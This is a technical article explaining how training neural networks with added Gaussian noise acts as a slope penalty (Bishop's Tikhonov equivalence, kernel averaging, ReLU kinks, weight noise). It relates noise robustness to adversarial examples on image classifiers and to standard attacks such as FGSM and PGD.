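# Training neural networks with added noise, and what it does to adversarial vulnerability

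## What training with noise is, and what an adversarial example is

Training with noise means adding small random numbers to a neural network's inputs, or to some other part of the network, while it learns from examples. Practitioners have used this technique since the late 1980s because a network trained this way often makes fewer mistakes on new data. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In 2013 researchers found that image classifiers that tolerate strong random noise can still misclassify images after much smaller changes, if someone chooses those changes well.

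### The classifier, the loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes $n$ numbers and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. For an image, the $n$ numbers are pixel brightnesses. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so $n = 784$. Each brightness is usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has $n = 3072$ (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each).

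Each image can be treated as a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, at least one for each class it can predict. The decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the two highest scores are equal. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) call the set of all points that the classifier gets wrong the "error set".

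Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, for which the network turns its scores into probabilities and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight (the adjustable numbers inside the network) changed a little, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over all the training examples, usually many times.

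The same calculation works with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to vary. It gives the input gradient, a list of $n$ slopes, one for each pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If a slope is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. A single pixel rarely matters much, but a few thousand tiny changes that each raise the loss can together raise it a lot.

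### Noise training as a procedure

In its most common form, noise training changes one step of ordinary training:

1. Pick a training example, an image $x$ with its label $y$.
2. Draw a fresh vector $\xi$ of $n$ random numbers, each from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Add the vector to the image to get $x + \xi$, and keep the label $y$.
4. Compute the loss on the noisy image and update the weights.
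5. Go back to the start. When the same image comes round again, draw a new vector for it.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) describes the noise as smearing out each data point, which makes it hard for the network to fit individual points exactly. *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* (Reed and Marks, 1999) explains that the network cannot simply memorise the training set, because it never receives exactly the same input twice. Keeping the original label assumes that slightly different inputs should have approximately the same output, as *Heuristics for Improving Generalization* (Reed and Marks, 1999) states. This is true for a photograph with a little speckle on it, but not when the noise level $\sigma$ is so large that the picture disappears.

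Training with noise reduced classification errors in a small experiment from the early 1990s. In *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, Koistinen and Holmstrom trained a network with 44 adjustable weights to separate two classes of four-dimensional points. They made ten noisy copies of each original point in advance, instead of drawing new noise at each presentation. With 44 original points, the average error rate fell from 28.1% without noise to 18.9% with it; with 176 points, it fell from 21.0% to 14.5%. The best possible classifier for the task has an error rate of 11.6%. The classes are smooth and artificial, which makes the task very favorable to the method, and Koistinen and Holmstrom warn against picking the amount of noise blindly. They chose the amount by holding out one training point at a time and checking how well the noisy copies of the others accounted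 for it.

Some later work also varies $\sigma$. Ford and colleagues draw $\sigma$ at random between zero and some upper limit, then add Gaussian noise of that strength, so the network trains on both nearly clean and very noisy images. They call this Gaussian data augmentation, a common name for training with Gaussian noise.

The training program can also add noise to the hidden units (the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output), to the weights, or to the gradients that drive the weight updates. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* covers noise in the inputs, outputs, weights and weight changes, and shows that weak output noise changes the training objective only by a constant, so it cannot improve generalisation. The noise can also stay on after training, when the network is in use. A smoothed classifier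 returns the class that its base network gives most often over many noisy copies of the input.

### How to measure the size of a change

Comparing random with deliberate changes requires a ruler, and the literature uses two. The L2 size of a change $\delta$ is its straight-line length, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any single coordinate:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

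The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of 0.1 but an L2 size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A limit $\epsilon$ on an adversarial change therefore means little unless one knows which norm it uses.

Random noise has a surprisingly definite L2 length. Each coordinate of a Gaussian noise vector is a random number whose square averages $\sigma^2$, so the squared length of the whole vector averages $n\sigma^2$. When $n$ is large, the unusually big coordinates and the unusually small ones nearly cancel out in the sum, and the length of almost every draw comes out close to

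$$\|\xi\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

For MNIST with $\sigma = 0.1$, the typical length of the noise vector is 2.8. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.07, so nearly every draw falls between 2.6 and 3.0. For CIFAR-10 at the same $\sigma$, Ford and colleagues give a length of about 5.54. The noisy copies of an image therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on the clean image, with practically none near the centre.

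### Adversarial examples and how to find them

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$, they searched for the smallest change $r$, measured by L2 norm, that makes the classifier give $x + r$ a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays within its permitted range. This change is impractical to compute exactly for a neural network, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. The result is an adversarial example only if the change is too small to alter what the picture shows; otherwise the new label might be correct.

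Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that a real attacker has no reason to look for the smallest change, and will do as much damage as possible within whatever limit applies. Most later work takes this approach, fixing the limit $\epsilon$ and maximizing the loss within it.

The quickest way to do that is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

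$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the weights, and $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer for a photograph. The L2 length of an FGSM change is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ (as long as no component of the gradient is exactly zero), which is also the typical length of Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \epsilon$. An FGSM change can therefore be compared with a noise vector of the same length, which differs from it only in direction.

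Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step carries a pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the method pulls that pixel back to the limit; this is the projection, written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The search usually begins at a random point within the limit, and a careful tester runs it several times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that an image's final losses were close together. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. This has not been proved, and a failed PGD attack does not rule out an adversarial example.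 Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

Adversarial training follows the procedure above but replaces the random vector with a change that FGSM or PGD computes against the current weights. The label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples equally. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, and their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attacks.

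### Average error and worst-case error

Put side by side, noise training and adversarial training differ in one place. Both look for weights that make a loss small on altered images:

$$\text{noise training:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\; L(\theta, x+\xi, y)\Big]$$

$$\text{adversarial training:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

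The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first line averages over random changes to each image, while the second takes the most damaging change within the limit.

A network can have a negligible average error on noisy copies of an image and still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose it misclassifies one in a million such copies. A tester who draws a thousand of them has about one chance in a thousand of finding a mistake, but an attacker needs only one misclassified point and can use the input gradient to search for it. Average error under noise and vulnerability to attack also concern different parts of the input space. On MNIST, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ lands about 2.8 away from the clean image in L2 distance, whereas an attacker with an L2 limit of 1 stays inside a ball that the noise almost never enters.

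Corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs with random or natural damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it as average performance over the kinds of damage a classifier is likely to meet, and contrasts it with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change tailored to that classifier. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness using the error set, which is the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly damaged image falls outside this set, and adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies more than $\epsilon$ away from it. A classifier can have high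 corruption robustness and low adversarial robustness, because the error set can lie very close to clean images while containing almost none of the randomly damaged ones.

### Chronology

Researchers were experimenting with noisy inputs by about 1990. Bishop credits Sietsma and Dow (1991) with showing experimentally that training with noise can improve generalisation. In 1995 he showed analytically that small input noise acts like a penalty on networks whose outputs change sharply with their inputs. For almost two decades, researchers studied training with noise as a way to reduce overfitting, and hardly anyone connected it with security.

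Research on attacking classifiers developed separately. Biggio and Roli trace it to work on spam filters in 2004 and follow it through malware detectors and other systems. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in deep image networks. FGSM followed in 2014 and PGD training in 2017.

Geometric results connected the two lines of research. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) related the random noise that a nonlinear classifier can withstand to the smallest change that fools it, extending an earlier result for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived bounds for those kinds of noise and checked them on deep image networks. In these results, the L2 length of the tolerable noise exceeds that of the smallest fooling change by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{n}$. In 2019, Ford and colleagues used this relation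 in reverse, predicting the distance to a network's nearest adversarial example from its error rate in Gaussian noise.

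## How small input noise penalises a steep network

In 1991 Sietsma and Dow reported that networks trained on noisy inputs did better on new data, and several researchers set out to explain why. Koistinen and Holmstrom measured the effect on a small curve-fitting task. They sampled the curve $0.4 \sin x + 0.5$ at random points, with measurement errors of standard deviation 0.1, and fitted a network with 40 adjustable weights. With 40 samples, the mean squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one was 0.0218 after ordinary training and 0.0104 after training on noisy copies of the samples. With 80 samples, the figures were 0.0076 and 0.0053. In this experiment they added noise to the targets as well as the inputs, and they admit picking favourable settings.

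In the usual explanation, if a network's output changes steeply with its input, a little input noise moves the output far from its target and raises the training error. The same noise has little effect where the output is nearly flat, so training with noise favours gentle slopes. A function with gentle slopes cannot bend sharply enough to pass through every stray data point. Bishop's 1995 paper makes this argument exact, or nearly exact, for small noise.

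### Deriving the penalty

Take a network with a single output $f(x)$ and a target $y$, and measure the error by half the squared difference, averaged over the data:

$$E = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[(f(x) - y)^2\big].$$

Now add a noise vector $\xi$ to the input. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives the new output in terms of the slopes and curvatures of $f$ at the clean input:

$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac12 \sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

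Write $e = f(x) - y$ for the error on the clean input, $a$ for the slope term and $b$ for the curvature term. The squared error on the noisy input is $(e + a + b)^2$. Multiplied out, and without the products that are of third order or higher in the noise, this is

$$e^2 + 2ea + a^2 + 2eb.$$

The next step is to average over the noise. Each $\xi_i$ has mean zero, so $2ea$ averages to zero. Different coordinates are uncorrelated and each $\xi_i^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, so $a^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared slopes. In $b$, only the terms with $i = j$ survive, and $2eb$ averages to $\sigma^2 e$ times the sum of the second derivatives. With the factor of one half restored, the error under noise is

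$$\tilde E \approx E + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (f(x) - y) \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right].$$

Bishop credits this intermediate result to Webb (1994), in *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks*. One circulating copy of Bishop's paper prints the second-derivative term with half the weight it has here. This is an error, because the term has its full weight in the same paper's cross-entropy formula and in Bishop's summary of the argument in a technical report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995). The error does not affect his conclusion, because he discards the term in the next step.

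He wanted to remove the second-derivative term for two reasons. Second derivatives take a lot of computation during training. The term also has no lower bound, because the network's curvature can be arbitrarily large and of either sign, so training that minimised such a penalty directly might never converge.

His argument for dropping it starts from the fact that the same input can come with different targets. Without noise, the function that minimises the squared error is the average target for each input, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$. With small noise the best function differs from that average by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. So at the minimum $f(x) - y$, averaged over the targets that go with $x$, is itself of order $\sigma^2$. The second-derivative term already has a factor $\sigma^2$ in front, which makes its whole contribution of order $\sigma^4$, too small to matter at this level of approximation.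 What remains is

$$\tilde E \approx E + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Small input noise acts as a Tikhonov penalty, a term added to the training error that grows with the squared derivatives of the fitted function. The noise variance sets the penalty's strength. For a network with several outputs, the penalty sums the squares of all entries in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input.

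For a linear model, the formula is exact at any noise level because the model's second derivatives are zero. Suppose $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The squared slopes sum to $9 + 16 = 25$, so noise adds $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 25 = 0.125$ to the error for any input and target.

A curved function shows the approximation at work. Let $f(x) = x^2$, with the input at 1, the target at 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$. The slope at 1 is 2, so the slope penalty is $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 4 = 0.02$. The exact calculation gives

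$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[((1+\xi)^2 - 1)^2\big] = \tfrac12\big(4\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4\big) = 0.02015.$$

The same example shows why individual errors can stay large. With a target of 0.5, noise adds 0.02515, because the output is too high and the function curves upward. With a target of 1.5, it adds only 0.01515. If each target occurs half the time, the two curvature terms cancel and the average is 0.02015 again, even though the network is wrong by 0.5 every time.

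### Matsuoka's earlier attempt

Before Bishop, Matsuoka (1992), in *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning*, tried to explain mathematically why noisy inputs help, and concluded that adding noise amounts to reducing the network's sensitivity to its inputs. This is close to the accepted answer, but the derivation was flawed. In *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation* (Chandran and Matsuoka, 1994), an exchange in the same journal, Chandran objected to an assumption behind the sensitivity formula, and Matsuoka conceded the point. *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"* (Grandvalet and Canu, 1995) then corrected both the calculations and the conclusions. Bishop notes in a footnote that Matsuoka's Taylor expansion was inconsistent and treated second-order terms incorrectly.

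The expansion of the output has to go to second order even if the final answer contains only first derivatives, because the curvature term multiplies the existing error and is of the same order as the squared slope. It is easy to leave this term out by mistake. Reed and Marks's textbook *Neural Smithing* (1999) keeps only the linear terms in its main derivation, which reaches the slope penalty in a few lines, and puts the second-order version in an appendix. The shorter derivation gives the same formula as Bishop's but doesn't show when the missing term is safe to ignore.

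### What the penalty does to the weights

In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so penalising squared slopes means penalising squared weights. This is weight decay, a much older and simpler technique, except that the noise version leaves out the bias, as Bishop notes. The bias is the constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs, so it does not affect the slope.

The linear case also shows which weights shrink. Choose axes along which the inputs vary independently, and let $v_j$ be the variance of the data along axis $j$. If ordinary training gives a weight $w_j$ on that axis, training with noise gives

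$$w_j' = \frac{v_j}{v_j + \sigma^2}\, w_j.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a direction along which the data have a standard deviation of 1 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with a standard deviation of 0.05 keeps 20%. So noise mostly shrinks the weights along directions in which the data barely vary, where the noise is larger than the signal and a large weight would amplify the noise.

Bishop pointed out that minimising the sum of the error and the slope penalty has the same effect without any noise. A third option is to train normally and then apply a correction to the finished weights. If normal training gives a single weight of 2 on inputs with variance 1, training with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ gives $2/1.25 = 1.6$. The correction formula gives 1.5 instead, because this noise is too large for the formula to be accurate.

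He preferred the explicit penalty to noise, largely because it took less computation. The training methods he was considering used the whole data set at every step, so averaging over noise meant making many copies of it (ten, in his own comparison). This objection is weaker for programs that update the weights after a few examples at a time, because they can draw a new noise vector each time they present an example, with almost no extra computation. The explicit penalty needs derivatives of derivatives. It was later used for other purposes, including defence against adversarial attack.

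### The version for classifiers

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy and not on squared error. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to the first class. Bishop carries out the same expansion, drops the terms that vanish at the minimum, and gets

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{f(1-f)} \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

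The extra factor $1/f(1-f)$ is 4 when the network is undecided and about 101 when its probability is 0.99. At first sight this means that the penalty falls hardest on confident answers. But the probability normally comes from a score $s(x)$ through the logistic function, $f = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and that function is very flat at both ends. A change in the score moves the probability by only $f(1-f)$ times as much. Substituting this into the formula turns the penalty into

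$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(1-f) \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

For a given steepness of the score, the cross-entropy penalty is largest at the decision boundary and shrinks away from it. If the squared slopes of the score sum to 100 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.125 for an undecided network and 0.005 for one that gives the right class a probability of 0.99. A network trained with cross-entropy can therefore reduce the penalty either by flattening its score or by pushing the score so far from the boundary that small noise does not matter. With squared error on the raw output, only flattening the score reduces the penalty.

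The score version needs fewer assumptions than the squared-error version. If the score is linear in the input, as in logistic regression, its second derivatives are zero, so the formula holds to order $\sigma^2$ for any weights, including those of a partly trained model.

### How far the equivalence holds

Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, treats a more general problem, training on inputs that have been shifted, rotated or otherwise distorted. Additive noise is the special case in which the distortion is a random shift of the input vector. His starting point is an identity that needs no Taylor expansion. For additive noise and one example it reads

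$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_\xi (f(x+\xi) - y)^2 = \tfrac12 (f(x)-y)^2 + \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}_\xi (f(x+\xi) - f(x))^2 + (f(x)-y)\,\mathbb{E}_\xi (f(x+\xi) - f(x)).$$

The middle term on the right is the intuitive one, which penalises any change in the output when only noise has changed the input. The last term measures how the error in fitting the data correlates with that change. Its average over targets is zero if the network's output equals the average target. Leen limits the result to the weights at the end of training, and he expects that the full error and the simplified one could behave differently during training. He also warns against increasing the noise to imitate a very strong penalty, because the neglected terms grow faster than the ones kept.

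Even at the end of training, the full penalty and the slope penalty match less closely than the word "equivalent" suggests. Bishop states that both have their minimum at the same function. But the second-derivative term, though tiny at the minimum, still adds a gradient to the error there, which moves the minimum by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The slope penalty moves it by an amount of the same order.

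One simple case can be solved by hand. Let the true relation be $y = x^2$, with inputs spread evenly over a very wide range and no error in the targets. For a noisy input $z = x + \xi$, the best output of a perfectly flexible network is the average of $(z - \xi)^2$, which is $z^2 + \sigma^2$. Minimising the squared error plus the slope penalty gives $x^2 + 2\sigma^2$ instead. Both methods raise the curve, but the slope penalty raises it twice as much. Keeping the second-derivative term at its full weight restores the correct answer. As $\sigma$ shrinks, both solutions approach $x^2$, so the methods are equivalent in the limit, but their corrections to $x^2$, which are all that a regulariser contributes, still differ by a factor of two.

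Guozhong An reached a similar view in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (1996). He derived the objective that noisy training minimises and concluded that input noise introduces penalty terms "related to, but distinct from" those of ordinary regularisation. In his simulations, input noise improved generalisation on both a regression problem and a classification problem, while weight noise helped only with classification. The slope penalty is best read as a good description of what small noise does, but training with the penalty instead of noise is a poor way to reproduce that effect exactly.

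The derivation also needs a network flexible enough to reach the average target. Otherwise, some error remains at the minimum, and so does the curvature term. In the $x^2$ example with a target of 0.5, that term accounted for about a fifth of the loss added by the noise.

How small the noise must be depends on the function. For $x^2$ at $x = 1$, the slope penalty is 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.5$, against a true value of 0.594, and 2 at $\sigma = 1$, against 3.5. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, treat the general case using heat conduction. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise changes it exactly as heat flow changes a temperature profile, with sharp peaks fading first and the noise variance corresponding to elapsed time. Bishop's formula is the first step of that process. They show that its accuracy depends on how smooth the network is globally, not just at the training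 points. This limits the formula's usefulness, because the networks that most need regularisation are the ones that are not smooth. Two years after Bishop's paper, they still called a justification of the benefits of noise "elusive".

The number of inputs also matters, because curvature shifts the average output by $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the second derivatives over all $n$ coordinates. With a second derivative of 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, one coordinate shifts the output by 0.0005. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have that curvature, the shift is 0.39. Noise that is barely visible in each pixel can therefore be too large for the expansion to be accurate.

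### Networks with kinks

Bishop's expansion assumes that the network has second derivatives. Many later networks use the ReLU, a hidden unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, with kinks where the regions meet. If the noise stays within one region, the slope penalty is exact for squared error. At a kink, the second derivative does not exist and the expansion fails.

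Take the plainest case, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, with the input exactly at the kink and a target of 0. Noise adds $\sigma^2/4$ to the error, or 0.0025 at $\sigma = 0.1$. The slope penalty gives 0 if one uses the slope on the left and 0.005 if one uses the slope on the right. The truth is halfway between, which is not too bad. But suppose the target is $-0.5$, so that the output is too high. The noise raises the average output by about $0.4\sigma$, and the addition to the error becomes

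$$0.5 \times 0.4\sigma + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} \approx 0.022.$$

Most of this grows with $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$, so the small-noise formula can be wrong by a large factor at a single point near a kink.

Averaging over a large dataset reduces the effect of kinks from order $\sigma$ to order $\sigma^2$. Only inputs within about $\sigma$ of a kink are affected, and if the inputs are smoothly spread out, the fraction affected is proportional to $\sigma$. Each affected input contributes a term of order $\sigma$, so the average is of order $\sigma^2$, and the kinks together act as one more curvature term. This does not hold for a small training set, or for a network with so many kinks that nearly every input lies close to one.

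For some hidden units the effect of noise can be worked out exactly, at any noise level. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, studied a network with one hidden layer, a linear output and hidden units whose response is an S-shaped curve, the cumulative Gaussian distribution. The average response of such a unit to noisy inputs is the same curve with smaller weights:

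$$w' = \frac{w}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 \|w\|_2^2}}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula barely changes a weight vector of length 1 but shrinks one of length 100 to about 9.95. No weight vector can end up longer than $1/\sigma$, which is 10 here. Even an infinitely steep unit, a step from 0 to 1, becomes a smooth ramp about as wide as the noise. Reed and colleagues checked the formula on a small network by averaging 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a grid, and the averages differed from the formula's values by 0.0145 (root mean square). The averaging took about 20 hours on a 386 personal computer, and the formula took a few seconds. The formula describes the average output of a fixed network. It does not cover what happens to the weights in training or hold for networks with several hidden layers. For a single hidden layer with a nonlinear output, Reed and colleagues claim only that the formula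 qualitatively resembles the true average, provided the output curve is not too sharp.

### A loophole in small data sets

Bishop worked in the limit of a large data set. With a finite data set, the penalty includes the squared slopes only at the training points. A large enough network can reduce both the error and the penalty to zero by passing through every target and being flat at each training point, however steep it is in between. Reed and Marks note that classical regularisation, by contrast, usually penalises steep slopes over the whole input space.

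Training with actual noise penalises some functions that the slope penalty misses, because the noisy copies land some way from the training point. A function that is flat at a data point but jumps at a distance of 0.05 incurs no slope penalty there. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ in one dimension, about three copies in ten fall beyond the jump. Reed and Marks illustrate the effect of noise with a network of 671 weights and only 31 training points in the plane. Without noise, the network learned a contorted decision boundary. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and the same starting weights, the boundary was much smoother and showed no sign of overfitting even after very long training. They give pictures but no test error, so the example shows the smoothing, but better generalisation is only expected.

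A training program can also use both tools together, by adding an explicit slope penalty and evaluating it at the noisy input instead of the clean one. The same expansion shows what this does. Averaged over the noise, the squared slope at $x + \xi$ is approximately

$$\|\nabla f\|_2^2 + \sigma^2 \left[\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\right)^2 + \nabla f \cdot \nabla\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\Big)\right].$$

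The first term is the usual slope penalty. The first term in the square brackets penalises curvature, which the evasive network needs to be flat at the data points and steep beside them. The last term involves third derivatives and can have either sign, but it is zero wherever the slope is zero. For $f(x) = x^2$ the formula gives $4x^2 + 4\sigma^2$, which is exact. The explicit penalty has its own coefficient, so one can increase the smoothing without making the noise larger, whereas with plain noise $\sigma$ controls both.

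### Larger noise and the kernel average

There is another way to analyse noise training that does not need small noise or a Taylor expansion. Suppose there are $N$ training examples $(x_j, y_j)$, and the network receives a noisy input $z$. That input could in principle have started from any of the training points, though the nearby ones are much more likely. For Gaussian noise, the chance that it came from $x_j$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|z - x_j\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. The answer with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the targets, weighted by those chances:

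$$f^*(z) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\!\big(-\|z - x_j\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)\, y_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\!\big(-\|z - x_j\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

A network with no restrictions on its shape, trained for long enough with fresh noise, would converge to this function. Koistinen and Holmstrom identify it as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which statisticians had used since 1964 to draw smooth curves through scattered data. The noise level $\sigma$ acts as the bandwidth, the distance over which the estimator blends neighbouring points. Webb likewise found that the least-squares solution for a finite training set with noisy inputs has the form of a radial basis function network, built from bumps centred on particular points. For a classifier with targets of 1 and 0, the formula gives class probabilities, and cross-entropy leads to the same optimum.

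Two training points are enough to see what the bandwidth does. Put one at 0 with target 0 and another at 1 with target 1. The formula reduces to

$$f^*(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big((1 - 2z)/2\sigma^2\big)},$$

whose slope halfway between the points is $1/(4\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ that slope is 1, and the function is a gentle ramp that misses the training targets by 0.12. With $\sigma = 0.1$ it fits both targets almost perfectly, but the slope at the midpoint is 25. Small noise has flattened the function around the data and pushed all the steepness into the gap. This is not what the phrase "noise penalises slopes" would lead one to expect, and the reason is that the penalty applies only where noisy copies land.

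The choice of $\sigma$ is therefore a compromise, and the best value depends on how much data there is. Holmstrom and Koistinen (1992), in *Using additive noise in back-propagation training*, used the kernel view to derive rules for choosing the noise and to show that, under suitable conditions, the method approaches the right answer as the data set grows. They state that they have not proved that noise always improves generalisation. In their earlier classification experiment, with two classes whose standard deviations were 1 and 2 in each coordinate, the selected noise levels fell as the data increased, averaging 0.82 and 1.61 with 44 training points and 0.67 and 1.35 with 176. Even the lower values are about two thirds of the class's standard deviation, too large to count as the small noise that Bishop's derivation assumes.

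In the same experiments, the kernel average computed directly did better than a noise-trained network on one task and worse on the other. On the sine curve with 40 samples, its mean squared distance from the truth was about 0.004, less than half that of the network. On the classification task, the best kernel version made 20.1% errors with 44 points and 16.4% with 176, in each case between one and two percentage points more than the network. Noise pushes a network towards the kernel average, but a real network also has a limited number of weights and tends towards certain shapes, and these restrictions evidently helped on the classification task.

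Suppose two training images of different classes lie 5 apart in L2 distance and $\sigma = 0.1$. The surface halfway between them is 2.5 from each. A noise vector on MNIST has a total length of about 2.8, but its component along the line joining the two images has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a noisy copy would need a draw 25 standard deviations out to cross the halfway surface. In practice, every noisy copy stays closer to its original than to the other image, so the weights in the formula are almost exactly 1 and 0, and the kernel average becomes the label of the nearest training image. A flexible network can therefore fit every noisy copy it will receive, while the architecture and training procedure determine its behaviour elsewhere.

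## Noise on hidden units, weights and gradients

Input noise penalises the slope of the output with respect to the input. By the same Taylor expansion, weight noise penalises the slope with respect to the weights, which a network can reduce without becoming less sensitive to its input. A benefit found for noise in one place therefore does not necessarily carry over to another.

### Weight noise and tolerance to damage

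Early interest in weight errors came from hardware, because analogue circuits hold weights only approximately. Around 1990, engineers wanted to know how much inaccuracy a network could tolerate. In *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990) studied networks of threshold units, which output +1 or −1 depending on the sign of their weighted sum. They derived an approximate formula for the probability that an output unit gives the wrong answer when the weights are off by a given percentage. This probability rises with the percentage and with the number of layers, but hardly depends on the number of units per layer once the layers are large.

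Geometry explains why the error rate doesn't depend on the number of weights. Suppose random errors add to a unit's weight vector a change one tenth its length. In many dimensions a random change is almost perpendicular to the vector, so it turns the vector by about 5.7 degrees. The unit's output changes only if the input lies between the old boundary and the new one, which for a random input has probability 5.7/180, or 3.2%. The next layer has its own weight errors and also receives some flipped inputs. For random weights and inputs, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 12% in the second layer and 23% in the third.

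Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, put such errors into the training on purpose. They multiplied each weight $w_j$ by $1 + \Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance $v$. Expanding the squared error to second order gives

$$\tilde E \approx E + \frac{v}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_j w_j^2 \left\{\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}\right)^2 + (f(x)-y)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_j^2}\right\}\right].$$

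This result has the same form as the one for input noise, with weights in place of inputs. The first term favours networks that spread their dependence over many weights. Suppose an output is $w_1 + w_2$ and the target is 2. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) fit equally well, but the sum of squares in the penalty is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second. If a fault then removes $w_1$, the first network loses its whole output and the second loses half.

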